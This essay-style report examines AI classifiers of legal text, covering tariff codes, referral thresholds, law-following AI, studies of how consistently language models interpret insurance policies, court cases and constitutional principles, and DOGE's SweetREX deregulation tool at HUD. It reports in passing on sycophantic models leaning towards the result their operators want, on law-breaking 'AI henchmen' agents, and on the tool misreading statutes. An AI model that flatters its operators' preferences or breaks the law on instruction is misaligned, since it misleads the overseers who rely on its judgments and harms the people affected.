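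A steered description changes the words without changing the product. Calling a phone film self-adhesive when it isn't is false, and customs law already deals with false statements. A description in which every word is true is harder to deal with. "New van with two rows of seats and seat belts" was accurate for the Transit Connect when it reached the port, but it left out that a subcontractor was about to remove the second row.

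Software makes this kind of steering easy. A seller can submit forty versions of a description and keep the one that produces the lowest duty, whereas an officer would probably get suspicious long before that. To counter this, the system can ask for the facts that would support the competing heading. For a van, it would ask who ordered it and whether anyone will remove the seats after import. The developer can also log repeated attempts to classify the same product, so that a reviewer sees the discarded descriptions.

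### When should the system refer a case?

For cases that remain doubtful, a developer needs a rule for abstention. Suppose a review costs c, a wrong code costs L, and the system's answer has a probability p of being wrong. Accepting the answer costs pL on average. A review costs c, assuming for now that the reviewer always finds the right code. The review is worth its cost when c is less than pL, so the system should refer the case when:

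p > c/L

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $500, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 4 percent. For the Ford van, with a $50 review and $4,500 at stake, that threshold is about 1.1 percent. TariffLens, a vendor, advises automating routine shipments at 95 percent confidence. This implies a threshold of 5 percent, which makes sense only if an error costs no more than twenty times as much as a review.

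Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share r of cases wrong, a review costs c + rL, and the threshold rises to r + c/L. The human experts in Yang and colleagues' test got about 5 percent of the products wrong. At that rate, the threshold rises from 4 percent to 9 percent. This assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on all cases, which is optimistic because the cases the system refers to them are likely to be harder.

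L also depends on how many parcels share the same reading. If the wrong code changes the duty on one parcel by $1.50, a $20 review of that parcel is never worthwhile. But if the software uses the same reading for 10,000 parcels, the error costs $15,000 and the threshold falls to 0.13 percent. For cheap goods, reviewing the reading once makes more sense than applying the formula to each parcel.

L also depends on whose loss it measures. If customs notices only one underpayment in a hundred, a $500 error costs the importer an average of $5, before any penalty. An importer using the formula would then never pay for a $20 review, but the treasury loses $500 each time customs misses the error.

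### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the law

Even with the right costs, the formula treats doubt about what a product is like the same as doubt about how customs would classify it. Suppose the phone film in Zhang and colleagues' example certainly belongs under heading 3919 if it is self-adhesive, and there is a 70 percent chance that it is. Suppose also that everyone knows how their HDMI cable is built, but there is a 70 percent chance that customs would classify it with other conductors rather than with coaxial cables. The system reports 70 percent confidence in both cases.

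The calculation behind both scores is:

P(code) = Σ P(facts) × P(code | facts)

The sum runs over the possible versions of the facts. For the film, the uncertain term is P(facts), and the seller can remove the doubt by answering one question. For the cable, the uncertain term is P(code | facts), and more information about the cable won't help. Someone with the authority to choose a reading has to do so, because a reviewer without it can only offer another opinion.

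The customs service already has a procedure for such questions. When the Baltimore specialists were unsure how to classify Ford's vans, they asked headquarters for "internal advice". Headquarters received the request on June 8, 2012, and answered nearly eight months later. The wait was long, but one answer can cover every later van of the same design.

A system could separately estimate doubt about the facts and doubt about the rule's meaning. It could vary an uncertain fact and check whether the code changes. It could also hold the facts fixed and have several interpreters apply the rule, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) does with the principles that govern AI models. The separation will sometimes fail, because the interpretation of the rule determines which facts matter. What happened to Ford's seats at the port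 was irrelevant under the trade court's interpretation but important under the appeals court's.

### Law-following AI and legal alignment

Most research on aligning AI with law concerns systems that act, such as agents that move money or write software. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They worry most about government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits after harm occurs, and they want agencies to test agents for lawfulness before using them.

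They prefer law to a developer's own list of values because public institutions that people recognise as legitimate make it and courts can resolve disputes about it. Kolt and colleagues make a similar case and suggest three uses of law in alignment. Developers can use legal rules to specify what a system should do, methods of legal interpretation to guide it when the rules are unclear, and legal relationships, such as an agent's duties to a client, as models for trustworthy systems. They regard compliance with law as a minimum standard, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

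*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further, arguing that law and alignment have the same structure, so methods from one may well work in the other. Tariff classification partly supports this, since a model can learn to compare headings and apply precedents much as a judge does. But a judge's method is acceptable partly because the losing side can appeal, and a developer can't add a right of appeal by putting rules of interpretation in a prompt.

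One objection is that law is often too unclear to serve as a target. Kolt and colleagues reply that any instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including those AI companies write now, and that law at least has precedents and procedures for settling disputes. I think they are right about the comparison. Their reply also implies that the system has to use those procedures when a question is open, so a classifier should refer the question instead of deciding it.

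*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises a dilemma for systems meant to follow the law. A system that follows the letter may exploit loopholes, but if it follows the spirit, somebody has to decide what the spirit is, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. Both risks are smaller in customs than in criminal law, because the tariff has detailed notes and a long record of decisions, but the Ford case shows that they still exist.

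Automation could also make law too rigid. The report on the 2025 workshop notes that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and that constant monitoring could enforce rules more strictly than lawmakers ever expected. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that one judge could change the behaviour of every law-following system at once. If all classifiers had followed the latest judgment on the Transit Connect, they would have switched to 8703 in 2017 and back to 8704 in 2019. To limit this power, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having panels of randomly chosen judges hear disputes over such systems.

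### A working definition

Alignment for a classifier of legal text could mean that, given an honest description and the relevant date, the system returns the category that the highest applicable legal authority supports, regardless of who runs it or how the category affects them. It would also request any missing fact that could change the answer. If the authorities leave more than one reading open, it would show the competing readings and refer the choice to someone with the power to make it.

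This definition would sometimes produce answers that courts later reject. In early 2018 it would have favoured 8703 for Ford's van, because a court had overruled the agency. A good system would also have reported that an appeal was pending, but an importer who relied on the code could still have owed the higher duty.

The system also has to recognise when a rule's meaning is open to dispute. A model prone to what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse may treat a contested question as settled and never refer it to a person. If it does recognise contested questions, it may refer more than people can handle. Thirteen percent of the 112,000 dutiable packages that UPS was clearing each day in September 2025 would be about 14,700, more than the 11,200 that its staff were already handling. The number would probably be lower, because everyday shipments are repetitive and one ruling can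 settle many of them. Even so, a company would have a strong reason to set the threshold for referral so that fewer cases reached a person.

Referral is also little use when the people in charge want the wrong answer. Under this definition, a classifier in the Robodebt scheme should have reported that the law might not allow income averaging and referred the question to someone with authority. That would probably have been the department running the scheme, which went ahead despite receiving the same warning in legal advice in 2014.

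## Do language models read a rule consistently, and as people would?

A classifier of legal text should read a rule the same way whenever the facts and the law are the same, even if the question is worded differently. Accuracy on tariff codes is a poor guide to this consistency, because most tests describe each product to the model in only one way. Researchers have studied consistency mainly with insurance policies, court cases and the written principles that AI companies use to train their models. Some found that adding the word "not" to a question can flip a model's reading. Others found that models apply the law more consistently than federal judges do.

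### Snell and Deleon

Much of this research responds to Kevin Newsom, a judge on a US federal appeals court. In 2024 his court heard *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, about a contractor who had put an in-ground trampoline in a family's back garden. The family's daughter hurt herself on it, and the contractor's policy covered injuries arising from his "landscaping". American judges often give such a word its ordinary meaning, the one an ordinary speaker of English would understand. Newsom asked a chatbot "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" and described the experiment in a separate opinion. He found the answer helpful, although the case turned on something else, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

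In *United States v. Deleon*, also in 2024, Newsom asked the same question about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines. The issue was whether threatening people with a gun counts as physically restraining them.

He argued that models train on so much writing, from novels to comment threads, that they can predict how ordinary people use words. Later, in *Deleon*, he was more cautious and gave them only an "auxiliary role" beside dictionaries. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) doubt the argument, which assumes that a model can report how words are used in its training data. They think it more likely that the model imitates what people have written about words, for example in dictionaries and online forums. In that case, its answer may add little to what a judge could find in a dictionary.

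Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) separates two problems with this use of chatbots. The method may not give the same result twice, and even if it is reliable, it may not measure ordinary meaning. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues made small changes to the wording of Newsom's queries and got the opposite conclusions, though they had only two cases and were trying to make the method fail.

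A judge may consult a model about a fact rather than the meaning of a word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention that Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked one whether leaving a dog in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. A vet could check that answer, but nobody can check the meaning of "landscaping" in the same way. The nearest substitute is to ask a lot of people what the word means.

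### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

Purushothama and colleagues used an earlier survey in which 1,338 American speakers of English read short stories about insurance claims and judged whether the policy covered the loss. There were 138 stories, and about thirty people judged each one. The researchers gave the same stories to fifteen models: GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and versions of Llama, OLMo, Ministral and Gemma. They chose mostly models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of text a model has read.

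The researchers asked about each story in nine ways without changing its facts. One wording asked whether the model agreed that "John is covered by the insurance", and another asked whether it agreed that "John is not covered by the insurance". A consistent reader who agrees with the first will disagree with the second. When the second wording replaced the first, the share of stories in which Llama-70B found the loss covered moved by 44 percentage points. For the version of the model trained to follow instructions, it moved by 46 points.

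The models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of fifteen models and 138 stories. Some models were following a simple answering pattern rather than guessing. A model that always answered yes, and picked option A whenever the options were lettered, would find John covered under five phrasings and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138 stories, probably because it followed this pattern and hardly used the policy, rather than changing its interpretation of it.

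GPT-4 did much better. It reached the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 stories, but under all nine in only five stories. One phrasing asked whether the model *disagreed* that John was *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. The people in the survey never saw the nine versions, so we don't know how often rewording would have changed their answers.

GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plain yes-or-no question, its R² was 0.60, meaning that a straight line through its scores accounts for 60 percent of the variation in how many people said yes. The researchers then used a cut-off to turn the scores into predictions of the majority's answer, which were right for 83 percent of the stories. Always answering "covered" would have been right for 61 percent. The 83 percent figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human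 answers to choose the cut-off.

Some of GPT-4's answers differed greatly from people's. In one story, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint runs through the floor. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 percent of people favoured it.

Whether 83 percent is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study by Eric Martínez, which used questions from decided American cases and found that GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of them. Martínez concluded that models can track ordinary people at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no sign of when. Martínez's comparison seems fairer for a routine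 decision that a hurried clerk would otherwise make. It is less reassuring when one side chooses the wording, because that side can keep rephrasing the question until it gets the answer it wants.

### The same words, twenty times

A model's verdict can change even when the question is worded identically. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three other models which side should win, twenty times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, set to zero.

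| Model | Questions with conflicting verdicts | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counts as unstable here if even one of the twenty verdicts differs. The likely cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a very slightly different total, which can change the answer when the choice is close. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme couldn't confirm this, because the companies don't publish how they run their models. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in either, and the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

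Claude gave the same verdict all twenty times on each of 447 questions that had split judges, so a consistent answer doesn't show that the law is settled. If a customs tool classified each product twenty times and flagged only those with conflicting codes, it would give no warning on most questions like these.

The court's verdict is an imperfect standard for such close cases, and o1's summaries may have favoured one side. The three models agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, far more often than any of them agreed with the court.

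### What newer models change

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider repeated the insurance experiment in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) with GPT-5, fewer phrasings and new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it could reason through the problem before answering, but its match with human judgment was still weak. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes the results similarly and adds that leading models still give some implausible answers when they have to choose yes or no.

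This is progress on the first of Grimmelmann and colleagues' problems, but much less on the second. It also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A user who rewords a question and gets a different answer knows something is wrong, but has no such clue when the model misreads "internal source" the same way every time.

Reasoning doesn't help with every legal task. Wardas (2026), in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, reports that reasoning models did worse at a legal classification task based on German employment contracts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a small test of eleven insurance scenarios with chains of exceptions, where a policy excludes a loss, restores cover in some circumstances and then limits that too. Tariff notes can have the same structure. GPT-5.3 got seven scenarios right and failed where the chains were long, while GPT-5.4 got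 ten. A difference of three scenarios is weak evidence of a trend, and the paper has withdrawn an earlier result for GPT-5.4 that nobody could reproduce. No one seems to have published a repeat of the larger experiments with the models released in autumn 2026.

### Five models and fifty-six rules

A study by He and colleagues tested rules much vaguer than those in insurance policies, which at least describe physical things such as baths and trampolines. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its Claude models, and turned each into a command such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B) then judged whether replies in a thousand real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half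 the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85 percent of them.

That count treats a lone dissenter the same as an even split, so He and colleagues also use a finer measure, entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Suppose twelve interpreters split nine to three on whether a reply complies. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. The entropy is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split six to six. It rises steeply at first, so a single dissenter among twelve gives 0.41.

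He and colleagues tried two ways to bring the number down. The first was to tell all five models how to interpret the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, for example narrowly by their words, broadly by their aim, or by one of ten more specific maxims that courts use. Each rule's entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no method. Many methods lowered it for some rules, but only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models leaned on average towards broad readings. Reading broadly is a substantive legal position, and in Toy Biz's case Customs wanted a broad reading of "doll".

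The second approach was to rewrite the rule. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, served as all the interpreters, applying each of the twelve methods in turn, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. One rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "not promote or condone" reduced the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. Rewriting a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity reduced it from 0.337 to 0.016.

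The first rewrite shows that interpreters can be brought to agree by changing what a rule means. It ended their disagreement about recipes by removing the duty to speak against torture. A bread recipe neither opposes torture nor condones it, so it arguably breaks the original rule but plainly satisfies the new one. One passage in the paper describes the change the other way round. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial shift in meaning, which seems too lenient. One of the two rewriting methods did penalise large edits, but it measured them in characters, and adding the word "not" can reverse a rule while changing very few characters.

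He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee the reading the rulemaker intended. In the action figure case, if twelve interpreters had all taken "representing" a human being to mean resembling one, they would all have called Longshot a doll. The entropy of their answers would have been zero, and all twelve would have been wrong under Barzilay's judgment.

### Models as judges

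Experiments that compare models with real judges give a very different impression. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that killed civilians, and the question was whether he could be guilty of aiding its crimes only if his help was "specifically directed" at them. Thirty-one US federal judges had already decided the same appeal in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The experiment varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding the conviction or reversing it. It also varied something with no bearing on the legal question, which was whether the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal.

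GPT-4o followed the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's character. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas about 40 percent of the judges did. Ninety-one students who had taken the same test behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges. The experiment has weak points. Only a handful of judges saw each version, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for it.

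None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which may explain much of the difference. Models learn law largely from published opinions, and these leave out influences that judges don't admit to or don't notice.

Posner and Saran later ran a second comparison, *Silicon Formalism*, between GPT-5 and 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the set-up. A driver causes an accident that injures a friend riding in the car, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law on that question was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did in 52 percent of cases.

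Legal scholars use the term formalism for following a legal rule even where the result seems unfair. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found formalism in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models instructed to do justice disregarded the rules. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

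This rigidity is hard to change with a prompt. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges and failed. Katz and Zamir had some success by telling models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, but the models remained far more rigid than people. The choice between telling a model to "follow the law" and telling it to "do justice" therefore matters a great deal. Whoever writes the instructions makes that choice in one sentence for every case, while judges balance the two case by case.

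Posner doesn't think that GPT's higher score makes it the better judge. In a lecture in April 2026, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His objection is weaker for customs, where nobody thinks a duty rate should depend on how likeable the importer is, and stronger for benefits. A formalist model instructed to apply Michigan's law on felony warrants would presumably have closed Walter Barry's file as reliably as the matching program did.

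### Which people?

Much of the law relies on what is reasonable rather than on a firm rule. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions of this kind to 500 people and 26 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked, for instance, how many minutes a traffic stop should take, or how many days someone may take to accept a contract that sets no deadline. About half of the people gave the figure they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the one they thought ideal. Each model answered every question twenty times.

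The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but varied less, and occasionally a model in effect applied a fixed rule where people's answers differed widely. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these last findings suggestive. They also told the models to answer without reasoning, so a system that reasons first might do better. Still, a lean towards the government would matter in an office that decides claims against the government, and it could not be detected from any single answer.

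*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models got the direction of lay judgments right but often exaggerated or understated the size of an effect. Their answers were also closer to lay intuition than to legal doctrine. These models were simulating ordinary people's judgments, while GPT-5 was deciding a case as a judge, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that models are formalists. The answers of Katz and Zamir's models changed just as readily when their instructions did.

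### How both sets of results can hold

Purushothama and colleagues changed the wording of the question while keeping the facts fixed, whereas Posner and Saran kept the wording and changed facts that the law treats as irrelevant. A model can ignore an irrelevant fact, such as a defendant's remorse, and still have trouble with a question that contains the word "not".

The legal questions also differ. The car accident question given to GPT-5 had a correct answer that a careful reader could work out from the materials. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose questions on which experienced judges had disagreed, and many of the insurance stories were meant to be borderline. In Hart's terms, the models look reliable in the core of a rule and much less reliable in the penumbra. Most of the instability also comes from models that were already old or small by 2026, but GPT-5's results suggest that newer models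 have improved more in consistency than in reading rules as people do.

Posner and Saran caution that a hundred runs of GPT-4o aren't equivalent to the separate readings of 31 judges, because the runs all come from one model. A model can vary little from run to run and still differ greatly from other models, and the five models in He and colleagues' study often gave different answers. A customs officer who receives entries from ten brokers could therefore see the same HDMI cable under two headings, even if each broker's software is consistent.

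## What happened when an AI tool judged which US housing regulations the law requires?

In 2025, staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had to respond to an AI tool's judgments about which parts of their regulations the law required. The tool, SweetREX, labelled each section of a regulation as "statutorily required" or not, and recommended deleting those it labelled as not required. Its makers worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk first oversaw. In their slides, they described the tool as an "AI solution for regulation extermination".

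SweetREX is named after Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming* describes Sweet as its primary developer and reports that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models. HUD later released instructions and slides for the tool to Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The news outlet The Lever was the first to report on these documents, and Jacobin published its account as *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026).

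### What the model had in front of it

The released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, shows that each section had its own row in a spreadsheet. The developers gave the model the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority. The model returned a yes or no with an explanation and marked individual clauses for deletion.

These inputs limited what the model could find. If the regulation's citations left out the statute that required a section, the model could have identified that statute only from its training. The slide on inputs doesn't list any court decisions, although courts often settle what a statute requires.

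"Required" can also be read strictly or loosely. Suppose a statute obliges HUD to make sure that subsidised homes are safe, and a section of its regulations calls for a smoke alarm on every floor. A strict reader would say the statute doesn't require that section, because it doesn't mention alarms. Another reader might say it does, because HUD can't carry out its duty without some rule about fire. One explanation in the guide addresses whether a statute was "implicitly necessitating" a section, so the tool apparently looked for implied requirements at least sometimes.

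### Nine criteria and one label

DOGE gave reviewers nine criteria for judging a regulation. It said they came from *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's decision on who interprets statutes, and from Executive Order 14219, President Trump's 2025 order on deregulation. A slide headed "Defining the Criteria for the AI to go After" lists almost the same criteria.

| Reason to delete a regulation | Kind of question |
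|---|---|
| 1. It lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Law |
| 2. It raises serious constitutional concerns | Law |
| 3. It rests on an unlawful delegation of power by Congress | Law |
| 4. It addresses a major issue without clear authorisation | Law, once someone has decided what is "major" |
| 5. Its costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits | Policy |
| 6. It unjustifiably impedes innovation or economic development | Policy |
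| 7. It places undue burdens on small or private businesses | Policy |
| 8. It only restates the statute | Drafting |
| 9. It explicitly classifies people by race | Mostly a reading of the regulation's text |

A lawyer can argue about the first four using the Constitution, statutes and past cases. Judging costs, innovation and burdens on business requires evidence about what a regulation does and a view of how much its benefits are worth. *Loper Bright* doesn't address whether a regulation costs too much. The slide on inputs doesn't mention any economic data, so the model may have had little besides its training to base those judgments on.

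The list contains only reasons to delete a regulation. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a source familiar with the records said that language models are sycophantic and would lean towards the result DOGE wanted. That may be true, but a model without this tendency would also lean towards deletion if it followed the list.

A statute can require a section of a regulation, allow it or rule it out, but the label recorded only whether the section was required. If Congress says that HUD "may" charge a fee, a section setting the fee is lawful but not required, even after *Loper Bright*. A "no" from SweetREX could therefore mean either that a section was unlawful or that HUD had lawfully chosen to adopt it, and the spreadsheet proposed deletion in both cases.

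The reviewers' answers mixed law and policy too. A housing specialist might agree that no statute required a section but want to keep it because it prevented fraud. Under the form's instructions, that specialist would choose "disagree", the same answer as someone who had found an error in the legal analysis. Reviewers could also disagree with a "yes" because they thought the section unnecessary "for another reason". Anyone counting the disagreements would have to read the explanations to learn how many were about the law.

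DOGE did recognise the difference in a presentation dated July 1, 2025, which Hannah Natanson and colleagues at The Washington Post obtained. *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025) reposted their article. The presentation sorted federal regulations into 38 percent that statutes require, 50 percent that they don't, and 12 percent that are "Not Required but Agency Needs". If staff were supposed to keep the regulations in that last group, DOGE expected them to overrule about 19 percent of the tool's "no" answers (12 of every 62). The Post couldn't establish where the percentages came from.

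### Who wrote the prompt?

According to one slide, DOGE enforced the executive order through more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering". HUD withheld the text, so outsiders can't see how the model combined nine criteria into a single yes-or-no answer. HUD also withheld the contents of the next slide, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". Under a high threshold, doubtful sections would presumably count as non-compliant, which could decide a large share of the cases.

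The released documents don't show who wrote the prompt. Sweet led the development, and Scott Langmack, who came to DOGE from a property technology company, sent the review instructions to HUD staff in May and June 2025, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Elliott (2026) reports in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* that some of the withheld files belonged to Langmack, including one called "RegulatoryAnalysisPrompt.pdf". That makes Langmack a likely author, though someone else may have written the file. Langmack's LinkedIn profile now lists the title of executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office.

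HUD withheld more than 100 documents, most of them under an exemption that protects officials' internal deliberations. Its stated reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the exemption exists so that people can speak candidly to each other, and that computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more sympathetic to HUD, saying that officials don't disclose every Google search and that working through a problem can take several prompts.

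Fagan's argument works better for early drafts than for the finished prompt. Once DOGE ran a prompt on every section, it was a standing instruction about how to read statutes, much like the manual for human reviewers, which HUD released. Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that the exemption is optional, so HUD could release the prompt too.

### The review form

The guide told staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". For each section, staff could agree with the tool, disagree, or exclude the section for a procedural reason, such as another repeal already in progress.

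| Reviewer's choice | Explanation requested | Further review of the section |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to delete it | None | None, apart from contact details and a note for the lawyers |
| Agree to keep it | None | Look for clauses to delete |
| Delete it against the tool's advice | About one sentence | None, apart from the same details |
| Keep it against the tool's advice | Three or four sentences | Look for clauses to delete |

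A reviewer who wanted to keep 100 sections that the tool would have deleted had to write 300 to 400 sentences and then go through each section clause by clause. Deleting 100 sections that the tool would have kept took about 100 sentences. Agreeing to 100 deletions required no writing unless the reviewer objected to the tool's reasoning.

An administration that wants fewer regulations can reasonably ask officials to justify the ones they keep. But the form required the least explanation for repeals, which HUD might later have to explain in detail because courts examine whether an agency had good reasons for them. When a reviewer simply agreed with the model, the only legal reason in that row was the one the model had written.

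The same software, SweetREX, then drafted the documents for the repeal. Reviewers recommended either a proposed rule, which invites public comments first, or a faster "direct final rule" for changes that nobody was likely to oppose. SweetREX would group any comments that made similar arguments, and staff would choose which ones to address in the final rule. If a tenants' group objected that SweetREX had misread a statute, the office would therefore have used SweetREX to summarise that objection.

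### The claimed time savings

DOGE promised to cut the work by 93 percent and multiply output by 15. Its slide gives average hours per section for four tasks, and the lawyers' share looks like this:

| Task | Lawyers' hours without AI | Lawyers' hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research what the statute requires and select what to keep | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the first rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
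| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

Cutting the time from 30 hours to 1.2 would save 96 percent, or multiply output by 25. The promised figures instead match a cut from 36 hours to 2.4, which FedScoop reports. The Post's article supports the 36-hour starting point, since the July presentation estimated 3.6 million hours for 100,000 regulations. The differences of 6 hours and 1.2 hours are presumably the policy staff's time. FedScoop describes all 36 hours as time spent on public comments, but on the slide that task takes lawyers only 10 hours.

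Ten hours for 100,000 comments is about a third of a second per comment. The figure is an average per section, and a rule can have many sections, but it still doesn't look like an estimate of how long people would take to read the comments. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. The true saving could be larger or smaller than DOGE claimed, because nobody has published a measurement of either the old process or the new one.

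The zeros in the first row show that DOGE allotted lawyers no time to work out what a statute requires, with or without AI, which is more troubling than the arithmetic. The guide asked the lead lawyer for each programme to sign off on every section, but it said that attorneys would join the discussions of staff changes only "at times" and "when they are available". If the policy staff spent all their 1.2 hours (72 minutes) per section on the first task, that was the time they had to check a legal conclusion and decide what to keep.

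### The case for the tool

DOGE repeatedly promised in its slides that agency policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions". Staff could reverse any proposed deletion, and lawyers were supposed to review and rewrite the drafts before sending them to the White House office that checks new rules. A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the aim was to add to the staff's judgment and expertise without replacing them.

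Supporters also had a practical reason to use AI, because federal regulations are too long for any team to reread quickly and many predate *Loper Bright*. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) argues that AI is well suited to showing staff where regulations duplicate or depart from statutes. The article also warns about invented material and raises the question of whether an AI summary checked by staff would satisfy the legal duty to consider public comments.

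A commentary by the Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, gives an example of how such a search can help. San Francisco's code required a report every two years on the city's newspaper racks, which no longer existed. Deciding to delete that section doesn't require a theory of interpretation. But Cato's AI specialists cautioned that the tools of 2025 often lost track of context in large sets of overlapping regulations. HUD's harder cases would have been sections like the smoke alarm rule, where the statute sets a goal and lets the department choose the means.

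### What HUD staff found

DOGE claimed in the July presentation that the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, and perhaps more than 1,000. At 72 minutes each, 1,083 sections would take 16 people two working weeks, but DOGE didn't report how many people took part or how long they spent. HUD told the Post that it had completed no decisions on using AI to cut regulations, so the 1,083 "decisions" were probably recommendations.

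One HUD employee who took part in the review said the tool had made several errors, and that in a few places it concluded that a regulation went beyond its statute when "the AI read the language wrong". The employee spoke anonymously and gave no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim or estimate an error rate from it. This kind of mistake matters most here because an official who accepts the false finding deletes a lawful regulation.

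The report also shows that the review could work, since a reviewer compared the tool's answer with the statute and noticed that they didn't match. We don't know how often other reviewers did this. Some employees told WIRED that the whole exercise was redundant.

### What became of the recommendations?

In July 2025 the White House said it had approved "no single plan" for using AI to cut regulations. By May 2026 it was still unclear, according to FedScoop's source, whether HUD had rescinded any regulation on SweetREX's advice. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses didn't list the tool. The July presentation also said AI had written all the deregulation documents at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a claim the Post couldn't confirm.

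The scale of deregulation isn't very informative either. DOGE expected to delete about 100,000 regulations by January 2026, while the administration's plan for 2026 targets 702, according to Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. The two figures may count different things, since one repeal can remove dozens of sections, but the gap suggests that most of DOGE's planned deletions made little progress.

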